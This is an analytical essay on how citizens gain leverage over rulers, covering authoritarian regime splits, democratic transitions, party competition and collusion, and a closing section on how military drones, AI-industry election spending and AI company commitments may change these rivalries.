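The Gulf states restrict citizenship but compete for rich and skilled foreigners. The UAE began offering long-term "golden visas" in 2019. Investors can qualify with a deposit of roughly $550,000, according to Al-Monitor's *Kuwait wooes wealthy foreigners with investor permit as war hits economy* (2026), and highly paid professionals can qualify through their jobs. In June 2026, a day after taking citizenship from 2,193 people, Kuwait announced a 15-year permit for investors who have at least $3.25 million in capital and employ Kuwaitis.

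The timing makes some sense, because an investor brings money and, unlike a citizen, can't claim a state job or a vote. The government can also decline to renew the investor's permit. Even great wealth may not make citizenship secure, since the people who lost theirs in October reportedly included a billionaire, Mahmoud Haidar.

These visas don't help most foreign residents. Kuwait has about 883,000 domestic workers, all of them foreign, who can lose their residency if they spend more than four months abroad without approval, while qualifying investors can stay away as long as they like. People on low wages can rarely bring their families, because Gulf states set minimum incomes for sponsoring relatives.

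Kuwait has also created a visa that lets some of its former citizens stay for up to ten years as foreign residents, People Matters reports, but only if they have recovered their old nationality or found a new one. Those who can do neither are in much the same position as the Bidoon. One Bidoon man told New Lines Magazine that he was better off than these former citizens, because he had a job and had spent years learning to live without a nationality.

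## Splits within authoritarian governments

Rival princes in Kuwait had some reason to court ordinary citizens, because an elected assembly had to confirm the crown prince. Most authoritarian rulers face no such vote, so a faction that wants the public's help must first let the public into politics, and it may then lose control of what follows.

### Hardliners and softliners

In *Transitions from Authoritarian Rule* (1986), a study mainly of southern Europe and Latin America, Guillermo O'Donnell and Philippe Schmitter argued that every transition begins with divisions inside the regime. Biekart (2015) quotes their definitions of hardliners and softliners in *Guillermo O’Donnell’s ‘Thoughtful Wishing’ about Democracy and Regime Change*. Hardliners believe authoritarian rule can and should last. Softliners may at first be just as willing to use repression, but they come to think the regime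 will eventually need some kind of election to be accepted. They want to allow some freedoms before then, often in the hope of staying in charge.

The claim is hard to test. Almost every government has more and less cautious members, so a historian who looks for a split after a regime has fallen will usually find one. Protest can also cause the split, as when ministers disagree about whether to shoot protesters.

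Softliners also have to consider whether others will join them. In an early paper, *Some Problems in the Study of the Transition to Democracy*, the political scientist Adam Przeworski treated each regime member's gain from backing reform as dependent on how many others backed it. A minister who backs reform alone may go to prison, while a large enough group can take over the government. Przeworski thought the critical step came when a group inside the regime looked for support outside it.

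### Przeworski's game

Przeworski's *Democracy and the Market* (1991) describes what happens next as a game. Softliners choose whether to open up politics. If they do, the opposition either accepts a limited role, such as a few seats in a tame parliament, or organizes independently. If it organizes, the softliners either join the hardliners in repressing it or accept reform that leads to democracy. The payoffs below are invented.

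| Outcome | Softliners | Opposition |
|---|---|---|
| No opening | 3 | 1 |
| Opening; the opposition accepts a limited role | 4 | 2 |
| Opening; the opposition organizes; softliners accept democracy | 2 | 4 |
| Opening; the opposition organizes; softliners repress it | 1 | 0 |

Once the opposition has organized, the softliners would choose democracy, which is worth 2 to them, over repression, which is worth 1. The opposition can foresee this, so it would respond to an opening by organizing. The softliners can foresee that an opening would leave them with 2, so they keep the dictatorship as it is and get 3.

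Now suppose that better policing makes repression easier, raising the softliners' payoff from it to 2.5. They would repress the opposition if it organized, so the opposition accepts a limited role, and the softliners can safely open up and get 4. Easier repression makes the regime less restrictive and even leaves the opposition slightly better off, with 2 instead of 1, but it does not bring democracy.

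If everyone knows the payoffs and nobody's preferences change, the game never ends in democracy. It can end in democracy if the softliners think repression is worth 2.5 when it is really worth 1. They open up, the opposition refuses a limited role, and the softliners have to accept democracy. Opening up can still be reasonable. If the softliners think there is a 60% chance that the opposition is weak enough to accept a limited role, an opening is worth 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.2 to them, slightly more than doing nothing. Surveillance that showed them the opposition's true strength would make such misjudgments rarer.

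The softliners can also change their minds if opposition moderates persuade them that under democracy they would stay out of prison and have a fair chance of winning elections. If democracy becomes worth 3 to them, they will prefer it to repression even when repression is easy. Some softliners may have wanted democracy all along but have to hide this from hardliners who could remove them.

### Spain and China

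Spain's dictator, Francisco Franco, filled the country's institutions with hardliners and chose Prince Juan Carlos to succeed him as head of state. Franco died in November 1975. Strikes spread that winter, and in March 1976 police killed five workers in the city of Vitoria. In July the new king appointed Adolfo Suárez, a career official of the regime, as prime minister. In *Democracy by Mistake*, the political scientist Daniel Treisman treats both men's rise as Franco's error, because Franco trusted Juan Carlos and let Suárez advance despite noticing Suárez's "dangerous" ambition.

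Suárez used the old regime's procedures to end it. In November 1976 Franco's parliament voted 425 to 59 to replace itself with an elected one, and 94% of those who voted in a referendum approved. Suárez had given senior generals the impression that he would not legalize the Communist Party, but he legalized it in April 1977. His new party won the election that June.

In October 1977 Spain's main parties, including the Communists, signed the Moncloa Pacts. They agreed to limit pay rises to about 22% when inflation was about 26%. In return, the government promised tax reform and more money for schools and unemployment benefits. Voters approved a new constitution in 1978, and it survived an attempted coup in 1981. Public social spending rose from about 15% of GDP in 1980 to about 19% in 1990, although high unemployment accounts for some of the increase.

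China's leaders split in public too. In April 1989 students gathered in Beijing's Tiananmen Square to mourn Hu Yaobang, a reformer whom party elders had forced out as leader. Zhao Ziyang, the Communist Party's general secretary, wanted to talk to them, but Premier Li Peng wanted to end the protests. Deng Xiaoping, the most powerful leader, sided with Li. Zhao refused to support martial law, but he had no troops and too few allies. On the night of June 3 the army began shooting its way into central Beijing, killing hundreds of people, possibly thousands. One general, Xu Qinxian, had refused to lead his soldiers against the protesters and went to prison, but other commanders obeyed. The party dismissed Zhao, who lived under house arrest until his death in 2005.

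In Przeworski's game, an opposition that expects repression accepts a limited role. The protesters in Beijing had reason to doubt that the army would shoot, partly because they could see that the leaders disagreed. The split encouraged people to protest, then left them exposed to repression when the softliners lost.

The purge ended hopes of political reform, but living standards kept rising. From the late 1990s, Chinese state firms laid off tens of millions of workers, many of whom protested. The government expanded a minimum income program for poor city residents, which reached about 20 million people by 2002. The payments were small, and the recipients had no say in them. Fear of unrest explains this help better than rivalry among leaders does, because by then no faction was openly seeking public support.

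### How authoritarian governments end

*Distributive Conflict and Regime Change* (Haggard, Kaufman and Teo, 2016), produced for Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman's book *Dictators and Democrats*, examines transitions to democracy between 1980 and 2008. It uses two existing lists because scholars disagree about what counts as a transition. In 42 of the 79 transitions on one list and 36 of the 73 on the other, poorer groups forced rulers out, or forced concessions from them, through protests that were at least partly about redistribution. It classes the rest as "elite-led".

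That almost even split is less reliable than it looks. In *Democratization During the Third Wave*, Haggard and Kaufman (2016) report that only 55.4% of one list's transitions also appear on the other, even when the dates are allowed to differ by two years. The poor also played little part in some of the protests. *Inequality and Regime Change* (Haggard and Kaufman 2012) describes how unions of civil servants and students led the opposition in Niger, where the students' union represented about 6% of school-aged children. In that earlier study, which covers transitions up to 2000, protests over redistribution mattered in 55–58% of transitions, but the share falls to about 30% when ambiguous cases are excluded.

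But "elite-led" transitions can involve mass protest. The category includes Czechoslovakia in 1989 and Serbia in 2000, where enormous crowds demanded change, though not mainly redistribution. Treisman found popular mobilization before 75–84% of democratizations since 1800, depending on the definition of democracy.

The elite-led category also covers much more than splits. Haggard and colleagues sorted 53 such cases from the two lists into three types:

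- In 15, rival members of the elite ousted the incumbents and then opened up politics.
- In 18, the incumbents started the process themselves.
- In 20, the incumbents came to respect rules or elections that they had already set up.

Paraguay is one of the 15. In February 1989 General Andrés Rodríguez, second in command to the dictator Alfredo Stroessner, overthrew him with help from a faction of the ruling Colorado Party. Haggard and Kaufman found that mass protest had posed no serious threat. The faction wanted to prolong its party's rule without Stroessner, and thought competitive elections could help. Rodríguez held an election within three months and won about three quarters of the vote.

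Such calculations seem to be rare. Treisman found that a party or faction probably extended democracy to win support against its rivals in only 3–8% of democratizations, and almost never after 1962. Compromises between deadlocked groups, whether rival elites or elites and the public, were more common, at 12–24%. On average, 74% of democratizations followed at least one significant mistake by the rulers. The two mistakes in Przeworski's game are promoting someone who is secretly a reformer or later becomes one, as in Spain, and offering concessions that get out of hand. Each contributed to roughly a tenth of cases. Rulers more often lost control by alienating the army or mishandling an election.

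The 74% figure depends on Treisman's judgment of what rulers could have done instead. A second researcher classified 14 of the cases and agreed about the 12 that Treisman had attributed to mistakes, but used the same sources. Treisman also counts a choice as a mistake if it rested on bad information, even when the reasoning was sound. A softliner who overestimates the chance that the opposition is weak could therefore act sensibly and still be counted as making a mistake.

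Some rulers give up dictatorship because they expect to keep winning. Slater and Wong's *The Strength to Concede* (2013) describes this pattern in Taiwan, South Korea and Indonesia. Their later book finds democratic experiments of this kind in six of twelve Asian cases. Taiwan's ruling party, the Kuomintang, won the first direct presidential election in 1996, lost power in 2000 and returned in 2008. The political scientist Michael Miller, quoted in Democracy Paradox's *Democratization Through Strength* (2022), argues that rulers are most likely to democratize when they either have little power left to lose or expect to keep most of it.

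Haggard and colleagues attribute South Korea's transition to democracy to mass pressure, while Slater and Wong stress the ruling party's confidence. Both have a point. Huge protests in June 1987 forced the government to accept a direct presidential election, and its candidate, Roh Tae-woo, then won with 37% of the vote because the opposition ran rival candidates. Taiwan's rulers also faced pressure, which Inside Story describes as rising demands from civil society and a growing opposition.

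All these counts cover only governments that opened up, so they leave out China in 1989 and every other split that ended in repression. They can show how transitions happened, but not how likely a split is to help the public.

### Constitutions written by outgoing rulers

Even when rulers give people the vote, they may limit what voters can do with it. Albertus and Menaldo, in *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy*, found that 80 of 122 new democracies since 1800 (66%) began with a constitution inherited from a dictatorship. Only 26 of the 80 replaced it while they were democracies. Such constitutions can protect former rulers from prosecution or require very large majorities for change. In Chile, General Augusto Pinochet's constitution reserved Senate seats for appointed members, which helped the right block reforms after he left the presidency in 1990. Spain also began its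 democracy under the old regime's laws but replaced them within about 18 months.

Using data from 1972 to 2008, Albertus and Menaldo (2013) found that democracy was associated with more redistribution only if elites had been politically weak during the transition, for example because they faced a threat of revolution. Redistribution was also greater where the new democracy wrote its own constitution. This may partly reflect who was already strong, since a powerful outgoing elite can write the constitution and can also resist taxes without its protection. The result held in a further test designed to address this problem, but the effects of the constitution and of elite strength are difficult to separate completely.

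Inherited rules do not always prevent generous provision. Sweden built much of its welfare state under a constitution from 1809, which it replaced only in 1974. Albertus and Menaldo emphasize how much South Africa's outgoing white government shaped the agreement that brought democracy in 1994. Inequality remained among the highest in the world, and white people kept much of the land and wealth. Yet the outgoing government had equalized old-age pensions across races in 1993, the year before most Black South Africans could vote. By 2025 about 19 million people were receiving regular grants, mostly for children and the old, and millions of unemployed adults received a smaller grant of 370 rand (about $20) a month. About a third of the labor force was unemployed, so many of these people had little leverage through work. They had gained equal political rights and a small income, but little of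 the country's wealth.

### What the public can offer a softliner

In the payoff table, softliners open up because they value an opening with a cooperative opposition at 4 and the old dictatorship at 3. In practice, much of that gain has come from organized workers. Spain's government needed unions to accept lower real wages. Treisman cites evidence that Poland's Communists brought the trade union Solidarity into politics in 1989 partly to win support for painful price rises. Both governments had seen from strikes what could happen without such cooperation. Citizens without jobs cannot offer to end a strike, so a softliner would have less reason to bargain with them.

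Citizens whose labor is no longer needed could still help softliners by demonstrating and voting. Softliners can use demonstrations to press their colleagues, as Liberal leaders did in Britain in 1884. In Spain, Suárez's referendum gave him a public mandate that hardliners found difficult to ignore. Spain also wanted to join the European Community, which admitted only democracies, whether or not their voters had jobs.

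These benefits depend on the softliners choosing an honest vote. If they only want calm, they may get it with temporary payments. Even if they hold elections, people without unions or parties of their own may get little beyond the right to vote. Haggard and Kaufman suggest that where poor people are not organized, elites can more easily use patronage and vote buying to keep control after a transition. In Paraguay, the Colorado Party, which had governed under Stroessner, kept winning presidential elections until 2008.

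## Electoral competition and party collusion

A vote like the one Paraguayans gained in 1989 is worth little to people without work unless politicians need it to win.

### How many supporters a leader needs

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three other political scientists developed selectorate theory in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). In their theory, a leader stays in power by keeping the support of a "winning coalition", which may be a few generals in a dictatorship or about half the voters in a democracy. The coalition's members come from the "selectorate", everyone with some say in choosing the leader.

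Suppose a leader has $100 million to spend in a country with 2 million voters. The leader can either divide it among the supporters needed to stay in power or spend it all on clinics worth $500 to each citizen.

| Supporters needed | Cash for each supporter | Value of the clinics to each supporter | Better way to keep their support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $10 million | $500 | Cash |
| 1,000 | $100,000 | $500 | Cash |
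| 1 million | $100 | $500 | Clinics |

Clinics become the better choice once the leader needs more than 200,000 supporters, because bribing that many people is too expensive, as in Lizzeri and Persico's model. The supporters' jobs don't affect this, so a million pensioners would give the leader as much reason to choose clinics as a million factory workers. But the leader can win without the other million voters, who may include everyone without a job. Those people could still use the clinics, though the leader would have no reason to pay them an income.

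The size of the selectorate, the pool from which a leader can draw supporters, also matters. If a dictator needs 1,000 supporters and can choose them from a million party members, a supporter who deserts has little chance of a place under the next leader. Supporters therefore stay loyal for smaller rewards, which leaves more for the dictator.

The statistical evidence for the theory is weaker than its logic. In 2008 Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone showed that the original tests had not properly separated coalition size from other features of democracy, and that many of the results no longer held when they corrected this.

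### One-party politics in the American South

In *Southern Politics in State and Nation* (1949), the political scientist V. O. Key argued that a lack of party competition hurt the poor. Democrats won nearly every election in the South, so the real contests were among loose factions within the party that formed around a candidate and soon dissolved. Voters could not tell which group to blame for bad government. Key thought this suited the rich, who mostly wanted to prevent change, while the "have-nots" needed a lasting organization to get anything done. Louisiana was a partial exception because Huey Long, elected governor in 1928, built a durable faction there by providing free schoolbooks and paved roads.

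Key's claim is hard to test because competitive states were also richer. In 1963 Richard Dawson and James Robinson found that wealth explained most of the link between party competition and welfare spending.

Closer elections may even help others more than they help the poor. In *Political Competition, Policy and Growth*, Besley, Persson and Sturm (2010) scored electoral competition in American states from −0.5, when one party got every vote, to 0, when the parties were level. As competition rose, states took less of people's income in tax and devoted more of their spending to capital projects such as roads. They were also more likely to have "right-to-work" laws, which weaken unions by banning compulsory fees, and their incomes grew faster. The pattern held inside and outside the South and did not depend on which party governed.

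In Besley and colleagues' model, a party with many committed voters, such as white Southerners who voted on race, can favor its friends at everyone else's expense. It has to please swing voters only when elections become close. Swing voters with jobs or businesses may well want growth and low taxes. Growth makes it easier to support people without work, but low taxes and weak unions do not help them directly. Besley and colleagues draw no conclusion about whether competition raises overall welfare, because some people may lose.

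Competition may also attract residents. Liu and Ngo (2012), in the working paper *Voting with Your Feet*, applied the same score to census data from 1940 to 2010. They estimate that a rise of 0.3, such as when the leading party's share falls from 90% to 60%, brings a state 21 to 36 more net migrants per 1,000 residents over five years. But by their figures, the average Southern score rose by only about 0.12 after 1960, which implies 9 to 15 more migrants per 1,000. They try to isolate the effect of competition with the Voting Rights Act of 1965, a federal law that removed major obstacles to Black voting. This method works only if the act affected migration through party competition alone, which is doubtful because it also changed how states treated Black residents. The study also doesn't show that the newcomers included people without work.

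### What the Voting Rights Act brought

The act provides better evidence of the value of votes themselves. It abolished the literacy tests that officials in some Southern states had used to keep Black citizens from registering. Black registration in those states rose from 33.8% in 1964 to 56.5% in 1968. Cascio and Washington (2014), in *Valuing the Vote*, compared those states with Southern states that had no such tests. Where the tests ended, state governments began sending relatively more money to counties with larger Black populations. An earlier draft (2012) put the gain for the average county at 12.4% over about fifteen years. Salon's *How the prison industrial complex is corrupting American elections* (2015) reports a later estimate of 16.4%.

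Nearly three quarters of state aid to Southern local governments went to education, and the draft found that more Black teenagers enrolled in school in the places that gained aid. The South had no Black governors in this period and few Black state legislators, so white politicians were mostly responding to new voters. George Wallace, who had promised "segregation forever" when he became governor of Alabama in 1963, was courting Black voters a decade later.

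Some of these voters were losing their work to machines. Machines picked less than a tenth of American cotton in 1950 and nearly all of it by 1970, so planters no longer needed most of the Black workers they had once tried to keep from leaving. In the winter of 1962–63, officials in Leflore County, Mississippi, stopped distributing federal surplus food to more than 20,000 people, most of them Black, while activists were helping residents register to vote. The Voting Rights Act gave such people the vote, and more state money followed, even though the Act did not revive demand for their labor.

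This is encouraging, but Cascio and Washington did not study displaced farmworkers separately, and many Black Southerners still had jobs that the region needed. Their figures show that votes brought money for schools and roads, but they leave out federal payments to individuals, so they don't show whether votes also brought people an income.

### Brazil's voting machines

Many poor Brazilians had the right to vote but could not cast a valid ballot. They had to write a candidate's name or number on paper, and 23% of adults could not read or write a simple note. In 1998 a voter in the state of São Paulo had to choose among 1,265 candidates for the state legislature alone. The government introduced voting machines that had a telephone-style keypad, displayed the candidate's photograph and warned voters about mistakes. It mainly wanted to count votes faster, and the machines' head designer later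 described the fall in spoiled votes as a surprise.

In 1998 there were enough machines only for municipalities with more than 40,500 registered voters. Fujiwara (2015), in *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health*, compared municipalities just above and below that cutoff. Turnout was about the same, but the machines raised the share of votes that were valid by about 12 percentage points, from 78%. The gain was about 15 points where illiteracy was high and 9 where it was lower. No such gap existed in 1994, when everyone voted on paper, or in 2002, when everyone used machines.

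State governments then put more of their budgets into health care. Fujiwara used the timing to show that the machines were probably responsible. Suppose 80% of voters in one state live in municipalities above the line, but only 20% in another. The more urban state gets most of its newly valid votes in 1998, and the more rural one in 2002. Health spending followed this pattern, growing faster in the more urban states after the 1998 election and in the more rural ones after 2002.

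A complete switch to voting machines raised health care's share of state budgets by an estimated 3.4 percentage points over eight years, an increase of about a third. Among mothers without primary schooling, the share of births with low weight fell by about 0.5 percentage points from an average of 7.7%. That share did not clearly change among more educated mothers, who relied less on public clinics. The exact size of these effects is uncertain because there are only 27 states. Total spending did not clearly rise, so the money came from other parts of the budget, mainly administration. Fujiwara could not rule out losses elsewhere.

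Most of these voters were probably poor workers, not people without work. But the machines only made more of their votes count. They did not make the voters' labor more valuable or a revolt more likely, so the response is strong evidence that politicians will help people for their votes alone. Once again, though, the voters got a public service rather than an income. Brazil's states had little power to offer an income, because the federal government ran most cash benefits.

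### Votes that politicians stop fearing

American women's suffrage had a similar effect at first. In *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History*, Miller (2008) found that child mortality fell by 8–15% after states gave women the vote, or about 20,000 fewer deaths a year. Fujiwara cites Miller's finding that health-related spending rose by 36% within a year. Health workers went door to door teaching hygiene.

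*Women's Preferences and Child Survival in American History* (Miller 2006), an earlier draft, found no sign that the effect of women's suffrage on child deaths differed between states that chose the reform and states on which the Nineteenth Amendment imposed it in 1920. This makes it less likely that the effect arose because states that cared more about children enfranchised women sooner. In addition, deaths fell only from infectious childhood diseases, which better hygiene could prevent.

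In 1921 Congress agreed to fund health education for mothers under the Sheppard-Towner Act, partly because members worried that women would vote as a bloc. It ended the program in 1929, when members had less reason to worry. Moehling and Thomasson (2012), in *The Political Economy of Saving Mothers and Babies*, found that the timing of women's suffrage affected states' participation, but that the effect was short-lived and did not influence their health spending after the program ended.

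*The Electoral Impact of Newly Enfranchised Groups* suggests that new voters' influence depends partly on how well they are organized. It compares counties with more and fewer women and finds that women's votes hurt conservative members of Congress only in states with the strongest suffrage organizations. Workers often organize through their jobs, which citizens without work could not do, but the suffrage movement shows that people can also organize outside the workplace.

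### Pensioners

Retired people are the clearest example of voters who do not work but still receive a large public income. In the 2024 US presidential election, about 75% of citizens aged 65 and over voted, compared with about 48% of those aged 18 to 24.

British governments have treated pensioners much better than the unemployed. The basic state pension rose from £115.95 a week in 2015–16 to £129.20 in 2019–20, while the main unemployment benefit for people aged 25 and over stayed at £73.10. In 2024 a new Labour government took a winter heating payment away from about 10 million pensioners. It restored the payment to most of them in 2025, after heavy losses in local elections. Other groups can sometimes win concessions too. That summer the government also retreated from cuts to disability benefits when more than 100 Labour members of Parliament objected.

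Party competition can extend pensions, which usually depend on past work, to people who never earned one. In 2001 Andrés Manuel López Obrador, then mayor of Mexico City, introduced a pension for residents aged 70 and over, whatever their work history. He ran for president in 2006 and narrowly lost. The next year the winner, who was from a rival party, began a similar pension for old people in small rural communities. Later governments extended it to cities and lowered the age to 65, and López Obrador made it universal after winning the presidency in 2018.

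Votes may explain less than these cases suggest. In 2004 Casey Mulligan, Ricard Gil and Xavier Sala-i-Martin found that democracies and dictatorships with similar incomes and populations spent similar amounts on pensions. Younger voters also have their own reasons to support pensions, since they expect to grow old and might otherwise have to support elderly relatives. A 30-year-old who has never worked and never will gets less sympathy. That could change if automation made most workers expect to lose their jobs, because they would then expect to need an income for people without work, just as they now expect to need a pension.

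### When parties agree not to compete

In 1995 the political scientists Richard Katz and Peter Mair argued that Western European parties were starting to form cartels, in which established parties share state resources and limit competition among themselves. As parties lost members, they came to depend on public subsidies. Losing an election hurt them less, because they kept their subsidies and might join the next coalition. In 2005 Mark Blyth and Katz added that such parties also limit competition over policy, by telling voters that governments can afford little and by leaving decisions to bodies such as central banks. This would especially harm people who live on benefits, because no large party would offer them more.

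Critics doubt that such agreements hold. Ruud Koole objected that parties had long had close ties to the state, and that a system open to newcomers is hardly a cartel. Herbert Kitschelt argued that each party has too much to gain by breaking the agreement. Subsidies have often gone to new parties as well as old ones, and in 2017 Emmanuel Macron's party, founded the year before, won both the French presidency and a parliamentary majority. Katz and Mair had expected outsiders to campaign against the cartel, but the success of such outsiders suggests that established parties cannot reliably enforce the cartel they want.

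Collusion is harder to sustain with more parties, or with leaders who expect to retire soon and so care less about later terms. Suppose two parties share jobs and subsidies worth 100 each term, so each gets 50. One could get 80 this term by promising idle voters a larger income, but the other would then compete too, leaving each with 30 in every later term. Sharing is the better choice if a party values each term at 60% or more of the one before. With three parties, each gets only 33 from sharing. If a party could still get 80 by breaking the agreement, and competition then left each with 20, it would have to value each term at about 78% or more of the one before for sharing to be the better choice.

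### Colombia's National Front

Colombia's Liberal and Conservative parties wrote their power-sharing agreement into the constitution. Fighting between them had killed around 200,000 people since the late 1940s, and General Gustavo Rojas Pinilla had seized power in 1953. After his fall, the parties created the National Front, which voters approved in a referendum in December 1957. From 1958 to 1974, they took turns holding the presidency and equally divided cabinet posts, seats in Congress and most government jobs, while no other party could hold office.

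The pact greatly reduced killing between the parties' supporters, which probably mattered more to poor villagers than any benefit. The referendum also reserved at least a tenth of the national budget for education. But neither party could gain seats by winning more votes, so neither had much reason to court new supporters. Turnout in congressional elections fell from nearly 70% in 1958 to under 40% in 1964. A 1961 land reform law redistributed little land, and in 1972 politicians and large landowners agreed to restrict redistribution further.

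Rojas found many supporters among the voters the parties had neglected. His movement got around the ban on other parties by running its candidates as Liberals or Conservatives. In 1970 he ran for president with strong support from the urban poor and officially lost by less than two percentage points. Many of his followers considered the count fraudulent. Competitive presidential elections returned in 1974, as the pact had provided, but the parties kept sharing cabinet posts until 1986. A new constitution opened politics further in 1991.

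### Indonesia's party cartel

After the dictator Suharto fell in 1998, Indonesian parties with very different ideologies joined the same cabinets, though no law required them to share power. The political scientist Dan Slater called this an "accountability trap" in 2004, because voters had no real opposition to turn to. President Abdurrahman Wahid dismissed ministers from rival parties, and in 2001 those parties helped remove him. His successor, Megawati Sukarnoputri, gave all the main parties a place in her cabinet.

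Indonesians have elected their president directly since 2004. Slater argued in 2018 that direct elections let presidents decide how widely to share power, and that an opposition sometimes survived. Megawati's party, PDI-P, stayed out of government from 2004 to 2014. Marcus Mietzner disputes calling Indonesia's parties a cartel, partly because they receive little public funding and depend more on rich donors.

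The present government fits Slater's account well. Prabowo Subianto lost two presidential elections to Joko Widodo, then joined Widodo's cabinet in 2019. He won in 2024 with Widodo's son as his running mate. Seven of the eight parties in parliament, which hold about 80% of the seats, came to support his government. The eighth, PDI-P, has no ministers but has avoided calling itself the opposition.

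In August 2025 protests broke out in Indonesia over a housing allowance for members of parliament of 50 million rupiah (about $3,000) a month, more than nine times Jakarta's minimum wage. At least ten people died in the unrest, including a delivery driver run over by a police vehicle. Parliament had hardly any opposition, and all the parties shared the benefit, so parliament dropped the allowance only under pressure from the protests.

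Poor Indonesians have gained more from elections for offices that parties find harder to divide among themselves. After voters began electing mayors and governors directly in 2005, many candidates promised free health care. A national health insurance program followed in 2014, and the government pays the premiums of nearly 100 million people. Prabowo's best-known promise in 2024 was free meals for schoolchildren and pregnant women. The program reached tens of millions of people within about a year, although contaminated food made thousands ill.

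Some of that competition is now at risk. By January 2026 most of the governing parties supported letting local legislatures choose mayors and governors, but parliamentary leaders then said they would not take up the change that year. National competition may increase, because in January 2025 the Constitutional Court struck down a rule that had kept smaller parties from nominating presidential candidates on their own.

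### What makes collusion easier

The theory and these cases suggest that parties can collude more easily when

- there are few of them, and the rules keep newcomers out;
- losers still get ministries, jobs or subsidies;
- they can quickly see when one of them breaks the agreement, and can punish it;
- they share a fear, such as civil war or a return to military rule;
- their money comes from the state or a few donors, not from many members;
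- the voters they neglect have no organization that can support a challenger.

Parties could collude more easily if idle citizens had no money to fund their own party and no workplace in which to organize one. But a large group of voters who all want a better income would also tempt any politician willing to break the agreement, as the urban poor tempted Rojas.

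## What artificial intelligence changes in these rivalries

*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho 2025) argues that elites who no longer needed people's work or military service would have a reason to undo reforms such as public education, and no reason to support a basic income. The paper explores this as an unlikely worst case. Even then, citizens without work could offer political support. Whether anyone would want it depends on what armies, parties, companies and states are competing for.

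### Soldiers and drones

American planners hope that machines can make up for numbers. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programs under one headquarters. He invoked the 1415 Battle of Agincourt, where an English army with longbows beat a larger French one. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November 30 memo that sets a target of October 1, 2027, for the command to begin operating. Congress would have to authorize the command, though according to the memo Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act. The memo also sets a deadline for instructing the services on careers in robotics, so officials evidently expect to need people to run the machines.

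Ukraine has gone further because it is short of soldiers. *Ukraine's ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026) reports that ground robots completed 7,511 supply and evacuation missions in January and 25,143 in August. But they mostly carry things. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that in one assault brigade, about 95% of robot missions moved supplies or casualties and only 2% involved combat. *Україна хоче замінити третину піхоти роботами* (ForUA, 2026) reports that robots may eventually do up to a third of the infantry's work at the front.

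The robots have not ended Ukraine's shortage of soldiers. Some units are at half strength, and the army has too few soldiers to exploit the openings that drones create, according to ABC News' *Ukraine grapples with a shortage of troops at the front* (2026). In March the defense minister said that about 2 million men were evading service and that about 200,000 soldiers had deserted or left their units without permission. In June he offered infantry higher pay and fixed terms, which is consistent with the old bargain between states and soldiers. But a government that needs people can also coerce them, and Ukrainian recruiters stop men on streets and trains and send those without exemptions into the army.

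In Ukraine, machines have so far changed what soldiers do more than they have reduced the need for soldiers. This is weaker evidence that citizens will keep their leverage at home, because dispersing an unarmed crowd is much easier than holding a 1,250-kilometer front against another army. A government might automate its riot police while it was still short of infantry. It would then need men of fighting age but have little to fear from other citizens.

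### Votes and money in the 2026 midterms

AI companies and their investors tried to influence November's congressional elections through super PACs, groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums but cannot donate to candidates. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that these groups, which were on opposing sides, spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Leading the Future, whose biggest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light regulation and a national law that would override state ones. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

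Their biggest fight was over a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written a state AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. In South Carolina, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million backing Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. On the same day, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

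These results don't prove that the money was useless. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that by late October only 5% of the groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counts nine defeats in twelve competitive races, but that includes races where most of the money came from cryptocurrency companies. Money can also influence an election by keeping candidates quiet. *'F*ck the Consultants'* (Common Dreams, 2026) quotes a complaint that candidates were avoiding the subject of AI for fear of attack ads.

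Voters were worried about AI, though other issues mattered more to most of them. 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). About 8 in 10 said it was very or extremely important for the government to protect workers, but few thought either party would handle AI better. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about 4 in 10 voters chose the economy as the country's most important issue, and about 3 in 10 chose the state of democracy. Democrats won control of Congress, and Chow thinks anger over data centers helped them (*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, 2026).

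Representative Ayanna Pressley, a Democrat, has made one of the more concrete offers to people who fear losing their work. *AI job-loss warnings renew interest in a federal job guarantee* (Main Street Independent, 2026) describes her resolution for a federal job guarantee paying at least $25 an hour, or about $52,000 a year for full-time work. Such a job would support people whose labor no employer wanted, provided they could work, but the resolution does not itself create the jobs. *AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America* (Garekar, 2026) reported in June that policymakers were also considering government stakes in AI companies, which could in principle pay citizens a dividend. Vice President JD Vance, a possible presidential candidate in 2028, has said that AI "will never replace human beings" (Stokel-Walker, *Where the candidates stand on AI*, 2026). A candidate who believes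 that has little reason to plan for people who lose their work permanently.

The parties could also fail these voters by agreeing with each other. Perriello (2026), in *To Wary Working People, AI Preemption Is the New Nafta*, sees a deep divide over AI between ordinary people and the powerful. Leaders of both parties backed NAFTA, the 1994 trade agreement between the United States, Canada and Mexico, and many factory workers blamed it for the loss of their jobs. If leaders of both parties sided with the AI companies, displaced workers could still vote, but they would have no major party on their side to vote for.

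The midterms are good evidence that votes still matter when AI companies spend heavily, but weaker evidence about citizens without work, because many of the voters had jobs and wanted to keep them. Those voters may find it easier to win a promise of support now, while they can still organize at work, than after they lose their jobs.

### AI companies and the government

On September 29, 2026, leading AI companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump. Reuters reported in December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

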